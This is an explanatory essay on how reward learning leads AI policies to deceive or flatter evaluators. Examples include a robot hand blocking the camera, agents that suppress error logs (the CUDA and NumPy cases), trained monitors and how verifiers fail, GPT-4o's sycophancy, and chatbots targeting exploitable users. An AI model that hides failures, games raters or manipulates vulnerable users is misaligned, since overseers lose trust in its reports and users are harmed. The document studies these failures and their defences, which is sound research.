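The programming result is less vulnerable to the critique. About 30 to 35 percent of the problem descriptions were too long for the policy's input and were cut off at the end. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But most problems reached the policy intact, and the two-test reward depended on running the program, so it partly measured correctness. The critics themselves thought it unlikely that these faults caused most of the effect.

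The control experiment also complicates the critique, because accuracy on the reading task rose when Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward. If that run used the same shortened stories, which seems likely, the policy could still learn to be right somewhat more often, perhaps from the minority of questions it could answer or from clues in the wording of the options. Much of the harm from shortening the stories would then have come through the reward model, which did little to reward the policy for using the information it had.

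### When being right is hard to learn

A policy can earn more approval by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. By the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate, its expected reward is a · T + (1 − a) · F, where a is its accuracy and T and F are the evaluator's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. A small increase in accuracy raises the reward by T − F per unit, which is the evaluator's discrimination. A small increase in F raises it by 1 − a per unit, the share of answers that are wrong. Shortening the stories kept a near one half, and judging without the story kept the reward model's T − F near zero, which left better arguments as almost the only way to raise the reward.

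Restoring the story doesn't remove the incentive to persuade. Suppose, for example, that accuracy a is 0.5 and that the average reward is T = 0.8 for correct answers and F = 0.4 for incorrect ones, which gives an expected reward of 0.6. Raising accuracy to 0.72 adds 0.088, while raising F to 0.6 adds 0.10, so the policy gains about as much from making wrong answers more convincing as from getting more answers right.

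Whether the policy first learns to be accurate or to make wrong answers convincing matters, because learning either one reduces the gain from the other. Once accuracy is 0.72, raising F to 0.6 adds only 0.056 because fewer answers are wrong. If the policy learns to make wrong answers convincing first, the evaluator's discrimination falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the same gain in accuracy adds 0.044, half of what it would have added before. A policy that can easily learn to be right will therefore gain less from persuasion later.

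*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a related mathematical argument. If a reward function gives several outputs the same top score, a tiny change in the reward can decide which of them the best policy produces, so the policy's behavior can change abruptly. The paper, which predates the critique, applies this argument to the results of Wen and colleagues as an example of what ordinary RLHF does. The argument applies especially well to a reward model that doesn't see the story. If right and wrong answers with equally good arguments get the same reward, even a slight preference for arguments with statistics is enough to determine what the policy writes.

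Xu also proves that the jump disappears if training rewards the policy for keeping its outputs varied. A small change in the reward then causes only a small change in the policy. The KL penalty has a similar effect, so a weak preference in the reward model matters most when training does little to keep the policy near its starting point.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is good evidence that a policy that cannot easily learn to be right can still learn to convince people that it is right, but weak evidence of how large this effect is in ordinary RLHF. The obstacles in their code were accidental or at least avoidable, but similar ones occur naturally when a task is beyond the policy's ability or when evaluators cannot check the answer. Supplying the full text worked in the replication because an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to answer many reading questions. It would help less on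 problems that the model could not solve even with all the information. Even the corrected policy was wrong 28 percent of the time. Nobody in either study asked people to judge those wrong answers, so they may have been more convincing than the wrong answers from before training.

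## Showing the evaluator only part of what happened

The reading policy in the experiment by Wen and colleagues invented quotations from a story that the reward model could not see. A policy can also benefit from an evaluator's limited view without inventing anything. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

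The robot learned through RLHF. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal. Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the policy's interactions with its environment.

The clips were accurate, but a single camera gives little information about depth, so a hand in front of a ball can look like a hand around it. Training could produce this behavior even if the robot had no information about the camera. If its hand happened to stop between the camera and the ball in a few early clips, people would prefer those clips, and training would make that position more common. The robot's behavior still induced the error, since people would presumably have rejected the same failed grasp with the hand a little to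 one side. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

Evaluators of language models have similar blind spots. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT users rate answers that draw on web pages they have not seen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model edited a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, leading the evaluator to believe the model had completed a checklist.

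### What training on a partial view rewards

Lang and colleagues built a mathematical model of the problem. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, and each run of the policy produces a sequence of states, s. The return G(s) is the total true reward of the states in that sequence. The evaluator sees only the observations O(s), such as a video or a log file, and different sequences can produce the same observations. The evaluator's belief B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability they assign to the sequence s′ after seeing O(s). They judge the run by the return they expect:

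G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all possible sequences s′

If a grasp is worth 1 and a miss is worth 0, a clip that makes the evaluator 80 percent sure of a grasp has a G_obs of 0.8, whether or not the robot is holding the ball.

The true value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average of G over the runs it produces. J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the same runs, so it measures how good the policy looks. Lang and colleagues assume that an evaluator comparing two runs usually prefers the one with the higher G_obs, with log-odds proportional to the difference. With unlimited comparisons, a reward model can recover G_obs for every run, up to a constant. Reinforcement learning on that reward model favors the policy with the highest J_obs.

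This result requires that a given state always produce the same observation. The policy sees the full state, so it can distinguish runs that look identical to the evaluator. Observations depend only on the environment's state, so the result doesn't cover anything the policy might say to persuade the evaluator.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can value a run too highly or not highly enough. Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately:

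overestimation error E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

On any run, at least one of E⁺ and E⁻ is zero. Averaging over a policy's runs (marked by a bar) therefore gives Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J.

A trained policy π shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs than a truly optimal policy π*. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than π* but a lower true value. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets a supervisor for one hour a week. Explaining last week's work takes 15 minutes, which leaves 45 for planning. If the student spends the whole hour explaining, the supervisor gets a fuller picture of the work, but they have no time to plan.

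Suppose π maximizes J_obs without being truly optimal, and π* does not maximize J_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that π must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof applies the equation above to each policy and subtracts:

[Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π)] = [J_obs(π) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π)]

π looks better than π* but is worse, so both brackets on the right are positive, and at least one bracket on the left must be positive too. π shows deceptive inflation if the first left bracket is positive and overjustification if the second is.

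This result follows mostly from the definitions, so it holds whatever the evaluator believes. For the same reason, it doesn't show how much true value is lost in training or which failure to expect.

### A failed installation that leaves no trace

Lang and colleagues illustrate how the outcome depends on beliefs with an AI agent that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which earns a reward of 1. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case the log still shows a success but not a failure. The evaluator dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure subtracts an additional r.

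A log that mentions only the drivers therefore has two explanations. Either the agent stopped after installing them, for a total of 1, or it hid a failed attempt, for a total of −4 − r. Let p_H be the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure after seeing this silent log. The evaluator then values the log at

(1 − p_H) · 1 + p_H · (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

A failure that appears in the log has a total of −4. Hiding it looks better if 1 − p_H(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

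p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the agent benefits from hiding a failure unless the evaluator is more than 83 percent sure that a silent log conceals one. The threshold is this high because the evaluator might instead believe that the agent never tried, which scores much better than a visible failure. With r = 5, the threshold falls to 50 percent. The chance of success does not affect the threshold, since a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent hides failures.

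That chance does affect which action is truly best. These are the average values of the three actions when r = 1:

| Chance of success | Action after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value if p_H = 0.5 | Apparent value if p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
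| 10% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install CUDA with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install CUDA with errors hidden | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

With a 50 percent chance of success, normal logging is actually the best policy. But if p_H is 0.5, hiding errors looks better to the evaluator by one point, so training selects it. The evaluator overestimates that policy by 1.5 on average, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation. If p_H is 0.9, normal logging looks best to the evaluator, so training selects it.

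Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by training reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The policy switched from hiding errors to logging normally exactly at the predicted point. Because the simulated evaluator followed the model's assumptions, the experiment confirms the calculation but provides no evidence about how suspicious real people are.

### The cost of suspicion

When the installation has a 10 percent chance of success, the best action is to stop. A trusting evaluator (p_H = 0.5) makes hiding errors look best, as before. A suspicious one (p_H = 0.9) makes normal logging look best, although it is 3.5 points worse than stopping. The policy then attempts an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better than a silent log. This is overjustification, since the policy gives up true value to avoid looking bad.

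In this example, an attempt with hidden errors leaves the same log as stopping if it fails, and a much better one if it succeeds. It therefore looks better than stopping however suspicious the evaluator is.

In a second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python, worth 1, and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy adds 5 if it succeeds and subtracts 1 if it fails. The normal installation logs only errors, so this time a success adds nothing to the log. A "verbose" setting also logs success, which subtracts 1 because the evaluator dislikes long logs. With a 50 percent chance of success, the true values are 3 for the normal installation, 2.5 for the verbose one and 1 for skipping NumPy.

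Suppose that an evaluator who sees no mention of NumPy is only 10 percent sure that the agent installed it. The verbose installation looks best, at 2.5, compared with 1.5 for skipping NumPy and 0.75 for the normal installation. The policy therefore gives up half a point of true value to show that it installed NumPy. If the evaluator is 90 percent sure, skipping looks best, at 5.5, and the policy does not try to install NumPy. Skipping starts to look better than the verbose installation at 30 percent. The normal installation never looks best, because skipping NumPy produces the same log without the risk of a visible failure.

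The formal definition of overjustification covers more than giving up true value to provide evidence. Lang and colleagues classify skipping NumPy as both overjustification and deceptive inflation. A policy that skips NumPy counts as overjustification because its true value is lower and the evaluator never underestimates that value, even though the policy provides no evidence.

In some situations, no feedback can lead to the best policy, whatever the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, a, b and c, where b and c look the same to the evaluator. The best policy aims for c but occasionally ends up with a. If the evaluator prefers how b and c look, training selects b, which always looks that way. If the evaluator prefers a, training selects a.

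### Treating silence as bad news

An evaluator who expects concealment could assume the worst about anything missing. Economists trace the analysis of this strategy to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's model, a salesman can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can check claims in a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising.

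Suppose ten sellers have products of quality 1 to 10, and each can prove its quality at no cost. If all of them stay silent, buyers will pay for the average quality, 5.5. The sellers of products rated 6 or higher can get more by disclosing, so they do. The remaining products have an average quality of 3, so the sellers of 4 and 5 disclose as well. The average falls to 2, so the seller of 3 discloses, and then to 1.5, so the seller of 2 discloses. Only the worst product is left, so buyers can infer its quality from its seller's silence. Economists call this process unravelling. Once buyers assume the worst when a seller is silent, a seller's best strategy is to disclose everything.

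For the CUDA installation, this degree of skepticism means setting p_H to 1. The evaluator then values a hidden failure at −4 − r, which is worse than a failure in the log, so the agent no longer gains by hiding it. But the evaluator values stopping after the drivers just as low. Unravelling requires that anyone with good news can prove it, and an agent that never attempted the installation cannot show this in the log. If the log recorded every command, the evaluator could distinguish stopping from a hidden failure, and both problems would disappear.

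The evaluator must also know what the policy could have shown. Milgrom's result depends on the buyer being able to detect missing information. A person watching the robot hand who doesn't think about depth has no reason to be suspicious, and a person reading a log of several thousand lines may not know which message should be there.

Disclosures must also be verifiable and carry no penalty. If they can't be verified, a policy can offer false evidence instead of staying silent, like the invented quotations in the reading experiment. In the NumPy example, suspicion does lead the policy to disclose, but the verbose log it uses to do so carries a one-point penalty. When proof is penalized, unravelling leads to this kind of overjustification.

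### When the policy changes and the evaluator's beliefs do not

In Milgrom's equilibrium, buyers' beliefs match what sellers do. But a policy keeps changing during training, so an evaluator's beliefs about it can become wrong even if they were accurate at first.

In one version of the CUDA example, attempts have a 50 percent chance of success and r = 1. The policy initially stops in 20 percent of runs, uses normal logging in 40 percent and hides errors in 40 percent. Half of the attempts with hidden errors fail, so 20 percent of all runs are hidden failures. Silent logs are equally likely to come from stopping or from a hidden failure, so an evaluator with p_H = 0.5 is exactly right. The policy's true and apparent values are both 2.8.

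Hiding errors nevertheless looks like the best of the three actions. If the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed, training produces a policy that always hides errors. The policy's apparent value rises to 4.5, while its true value rises only to 3.0. Every silent log now conceals a failure, but the evaluator still thinks half of them do. A reward model trained once, before reinforcement learning begins, has this problem because its scores reflect what evaluators believed about earlier outputs.

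Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J when the evaluator reasons ideally and knows exactly which policy produced the runs, conditions they call unrealistic. This evaluator still misjudges individual runs, but its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In the CUDA example, the evaluator's beliefs matched the initial policy and it still rewarded the wrong change, so being right on average about the current policy is not enough.

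An evaluator who kept updating p_H during training would do better here. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, so stopping becomes rare relative to hiding, and a growing share of silent logs conceal failures. Once p_H exceeds 5/6, normal logging looks best. As the policy adopts it, silent logs disappear, and the evaluator has to remain suspicious without seeing new cases of concealment. If p_H drops below 5/6, hiding errors looks best again.

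Updating beliefs does not help when the chance of success is 10 percent. Suppose the policy always stops, as it should, and the evaluator knows this and sets p_H to zero. Hiding errors would then have an apparent value of 2, compared with 1 for stopping, so the policy would start hiding errors. The evaluator would then grow more suspicious, until attempting the installation with normal logging looked best. The best policy is therefore unstable even with an evaluator who understands it perfectly.

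### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

If developers know what an evaluator believed happened, they can apply the feedback to that behavior. For example, if an evaluator approves thinking that a robot grasped a ball, when it only held its hand in front of the ball, the approval is evidence that grasping is good, but not that what the robot did is good.

Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four versions of the installation examples, with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training did not find the best action in any of them, while the corrected method found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case did not determine the rewards.

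The CUDA log has this ambiguity because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The evaluator's feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each is. A reward function that gives a huge value to success with errors suppressed, and a correspondingly low value to ordinary success, would fit the feedback just as well but encourage the policy to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that in cases without this ambiguity, such as the NumPy example, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred rewards.

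Specifying a person's probabilities for every possible sequence of states is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré describe runs by features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. In their model, the true return of a run is the sum of each feature's strength times its value to the evaluator. The evaluator's feedback is the same sum, but calculated with the strengths the evaluator believes the features have. Suppose only grasping matters, and an evaluator who is 80 percent sure of a grasp gives the clip a score of 0.8. A grasp must then be worth 1, and a run without one should get 0.

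Feedback is enough to determine the return of every run if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover the feature combinations that can occur. This requires the evaluator to believe, at least sometimes, that each possible fault is present. Evaluators do not have to notice a fault every time, but if they never recognize it, their feedback cannot show how much they would mind it.

Lang and Forré propose using a language model's internal representations as the features. Their simplest version applies when the evaluator can't see some of the information and couldn't recover it even with greater ability. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model might receive the full run but train on ratings based on a partial view, and so learn to reward failures the evaluator couldn't see. In their version, the reward model receives only what the evaluator saw during training, then scores full runs afterward.

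Lang and Forré suggest imitating the evaluator's understanding when the evaluator sees the evidence but fails to understand it. One could prompt a model to think like a typical evaluator or use an earlier, less capable version of the model. Lang and Forré have not tested the proposal and consider this step its most speculative part. The proposal also relies on a reward model that can see and understand what the evaluator could not.

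### A monitor that sees the whole run

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that hand-specified belief models do not carry over to open-ended tasks in ordinary language. They train a monitor model alongside the policy. The monitor reads the full run, including the policy's tool use, and writes a critique. A separate verifier gives the critique a score V of +c if it correctly exposes deception, 0 if it correctly reports that there was none, and −c otherwise. The monitor is trained to maximize V, and the policy's reward is the evaluator's score minus λ · V.

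Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier, deception is not worthwhile for the policy if the expected penalty exceeds the extra reward it gets from the evaluator's errors. In the CUDA example with a 50 percent chance of success and p_H = 0.5, this extra reward is 1.5 for a policy that hides errors. If c is 1 and the monitor exposes every hidden failure, the policy receives the penalty λ in half of its runs, so a λ above 3 is large enough.

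The verifier can also make mistakes, as long as its average score for any critique is off by less than c/2. Without these errors, the scores of correct and incorrect critiques of the same run differ by at least c, so errors below c/2 cannot reverse the order of their average scores. The penalty must also remain large enough to deter deception.

Li and colleagues tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It reduced deception in a role-playing task 26.0 percent more effectively than the best alternative. It also improved task success without deception by 15.3 percent on a search task and 39.8 percent on a shopping task. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one.

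The monitor keeps learning as the policy changes, so the method does not rely on fixed beliefs. But the verifier is a fixed language model, and the c/2 limit applies to every possible run and critique, including rare ones that training might produce. Wang's judges made far more mistakes after a policy had trained against them, so a low error rate at the start is weak evidence that a verifier will stay within the limit. The monitor also trains on the verifier's scores, so it might learn to make false accusations that the verifier accepts.

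Even a monitor that reads the full run cannot see what happens after it ends. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes the hidden information that Lang and colleagues model from people's mispredictions of an interaction's later consequences. A person who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how it will turn out.

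## Training on users' approval: the April 2025 ChatGPT update and simulated users

ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as soon as they read it, before they know how its advice will turn out. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, partly on a new reward based on these ratings, and released it on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it affirmed what users thought or felt at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

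### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) says the company had adjusted the model's default personality and "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) adds that the model had validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a case that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

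OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the information ChatGPT keeps about a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

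A modest change in weights can determine whether training discourages or encourages flattery. Suppose flattery raises the users' signal by 0.5 and lowers the primary signal by 0.2. If the users' signal has 10 percent of the weight, flattery changes the total reward by 0.1 · 0.5 − 0.9 · 0.2 = −0.13, so training discourages it. At 30 percent, the change is +0.01, so training encourages it. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

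OpenAI's offline tests before the release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

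The user trial was poorly suited to finding the problem. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage, which reflect much the same approval that the new signal rewarded. If flattery gets undeserved approval in training, it will probably get it in the trial too.

OpenAI's accounts leave the cause uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. It does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have isolated that signal's effect. In its April account, it also describes thumbs data as an ordinary part of training, so only the form or weight of the signal may have been new. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

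### Hearts and goodbyes

An experiment at Meta provides the controlled comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's message with a heart, which happens about once in a thousand messages. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, differing only in how much weight training gave this prediction, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

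| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, but the policy also learned to exploit a link between goodbyes and hearts. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The two versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

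Across ten earlier chatbots, the reward model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts. But hearts are a poor measure of quality, and Han and colleagues found that the reward model was bad at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies.

Meta's later work on chatbot characters relied less on such signals. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) made trained annotators' preferences the main reward because data on users' behavior remained noisy even after extensive filtering. They ended up using predictions of thumbs-up reactions and continued conversations only to select training examples.

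This did not prevent every failure. In one release, the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old one's 70.7 percent of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7 percent of the time on internal prompts. When real users tried the new version, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues have since treated a preference rate above 65 percent as a warning sign.

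### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Five months before the ChatGPT update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) examined what training on users' approval could do in more extreme cases. Language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them, and repeated the process.

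At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the policy could exploit. Within a few rounds of training, the policy learned to do the following:

- When users wanted encouragement to gamble, steal or take drugs, it encouraged them.
- When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it claimed success, ignored the attempt or suggested that the trip was a bad idea.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
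- When users hinted at their political views, it agreed strongly, however extreme the views were.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. These users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while other profiles suggested independence. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and gave the others appropriate advice.

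An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose exploitable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. A policy that treats everyone alike gets the highest average rating from honest advice unless more than 60 percent of users are exploitable. If the policy can tell the groups apart, it can encourage only the exploitable users, gaining 4 points on each without lowering the other users' ratings. If 2 percent of users are exploitable, this raises the average rating only from 7.94 to 8.02, which a developer could easily overlook.

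The policy could also learn to target users from a cue that did not suggest weakness. In one variation, half the users were exploitable, and their profiles differed from the others' only in saying that they liked red rather than blue. The policy learned to target the exploitable users faster than it had when their profiles described them as gullible. In another variation, both groups began their conversations identically, so the policy could distinguish them only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 percent of those with others. A policy trained on paid annotators' judgments usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

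### Filters and safety training

Williams and colleagues tried to remove the harmful behavior by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, reject harmful conversations before training. They tested filters based on a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

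In the booking task, the filter model could see the failed bookings, and its instructions stated that hiding errors from users was deceptive. The policy stopped claiming success but learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed most harmful conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

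Adding standard safety examples had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when they made up up to 75 percent of the training data. The examples improved the policy's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. Those tests were already poor at detecting this behavior. When 2 percent of the therapy users were exploitable, the trained policy scored the same as the original model, probably because the test questions rarely contained the cues that triggered the behavior.

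The results held for Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they depend on how the researchers told the simulated users to respond. They show that a policy can learn to identify and target an exploitable minority, but they don't measure how large that minority is among real people. Meta's experiment confirms that a policy can learn a trigger from real users' reactions, though a much milder one. The rate of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, but Han and colleagues did not test whether the policy treated vulnerable users differently.

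### A false belief as a readable answer key

Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Am I right?" The user held this belief before the policy replied, so its origin is exogenous. For this question, the belief works like an answer key that lists Sydney instead of Canberra.

But a policy has to learn a wrong answer key one question at a time. This user has stated the belief in the prompt, so a policy can learn to agree with whatever the user seems to believe and apply that rule to questions it has never seen. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on seven model families in which a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7 percent of the time on average.

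Δ measures only part of this incentive. Suppose that users who think Sydney is Australia's capital approve 40 percent of plain replies that say "No, it's Canberra", 60 percent of plain replies that say "Yes", and 75 percent of replies that say "Yes" and compliment the user's knowledge. Δ holds the answer fixed, so it includes only the 15 points gained from the compliment. Training also rewards the 20 points gained by changing the answer, for a total of 35.

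The compliment therefore induces an error in the strict sense. The user approves of the plain "Yes" because of a belief they already held, but this approval still occurs only if the policy gives an answer that appeals to that belief. To predict what training will encourage, it is more useful to know whether the policy can detect an opportunity to exploit an error than to know where the error came from.

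### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition under which training makes a policy agree with false beliefs more often. They used the idealized form of training described earlier, which multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(R/β). For a given prompt, let p be the original policy's probability of endorsing the user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(R/β) among replies that endorse it, and m₀ the average among replies that do not. Then

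change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If p is close to 0, as when the original policy is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes, agreement barely changes unless the difference in rewards is very large.

When β is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, agreement increases simply if endorsing replies receive a higher average reward than the others. With stronger optimization, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose p is 0.2 and every correcting reply receives a reward of 1. Endorsing replies receive 5 in one case out of ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. At β = 10, agreement falls from 20 to about 19 percent. At β = 1, it rises to about 59 percent, because training favors the rare endorsing replies that receive 5. A slight decline in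 sycophancy under weak optimization may therefore reverse when a developer optimizes more strongly.

Shapira and colleagues also traced the difference in average reward to people's choices between endorsing and correcting replies. If a standard reward model fits those choices exactly, endorsing replies get a higher average reward when the average log-odds of people choosing them is positive. This average can be negative even when people choose endorsing replies in most comparisons. Suppose people choose the endorsing reply 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth. They choose it 54 percent of the time overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.09 because the strong preference against it in the tenth pair outweighs the weak preference for it in the other nine.

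To measure how often real reward models favor agreement, the researchers took factual questions accompanied by a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of N replies increased agreement on those prompts as N grew, and reduced it on the rest. Optimization can therefore make a policy more sycophantic on a large minority of questions while making it more honest on most.

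Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, because a rater who holds the mistaken belief in a prompt will tend to prefer replies that repeat it. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own prompts when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers did not test the conjecture.

They also derived the smallest correction that would prevent agreement from increasing. When the user's belief is false, the correction subtracts β · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of each endorsing reply, if that amount is positive. In the example with β = 1, the penalty is about 1.76 and keeps agreement at 20 percent. The correction requires a detector that recognizes false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, such as by endorsing a belief through selective framing.

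### Policies that change their evaluators

In the cases so far, the evaluator stayed the same while the policy learned what the evaluator would approve. But a user who talks to a chatbot for months may come to want or believe different things, and then rate its replies differently. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a reward function that depends on the person's current state of mind, which the policy's actions can change.

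In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes the theories, so showing them is worth −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values them at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the total over three rounds depends on which version of Bob judges the result:

| Whose judgment counts | Always show theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
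| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is in each round | +100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the last row, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids the problem here, but if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts.

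These cases make it harder to say what counts as an evaluator error. If a chatbot convinces someone that Sydney is Australia's capital, their later approval of that answer is still a mistake, but if it changes what they want, there may be no neutral standard by which their new verdict is wrong. Carroll and colleagues define influence without settling that question. They compare how a person's reward function changes with the system to how it would have changed if the system had done nothing.

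After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could discourage tactics such as clickbait, which attracts people at first but later loses their trust. But a longer horizon can also increase the reward for influencing users. In Bob's case, showing him the theories loses 100 over one round, breaks even over two, and comes out ahead only over three or more.

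Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each could either encourage undesirable influence or prevent the system from doing much. One of the cautious objectives allows only policies that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as doing nothing, and in Bob's case the only such policy is to do nothing.

Williams and colleagues call their policies' behavior "feedback gaming" to distinguish it from deeper and more lasting changes to users. Most of their evidence comes from conversations of one or two turns. Training became unstable when they used conversations of up to ten turns, and it did not produce significantly more harmful behavior.

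*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made human users' attitudes more extreme and more certain. The users also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbots again.

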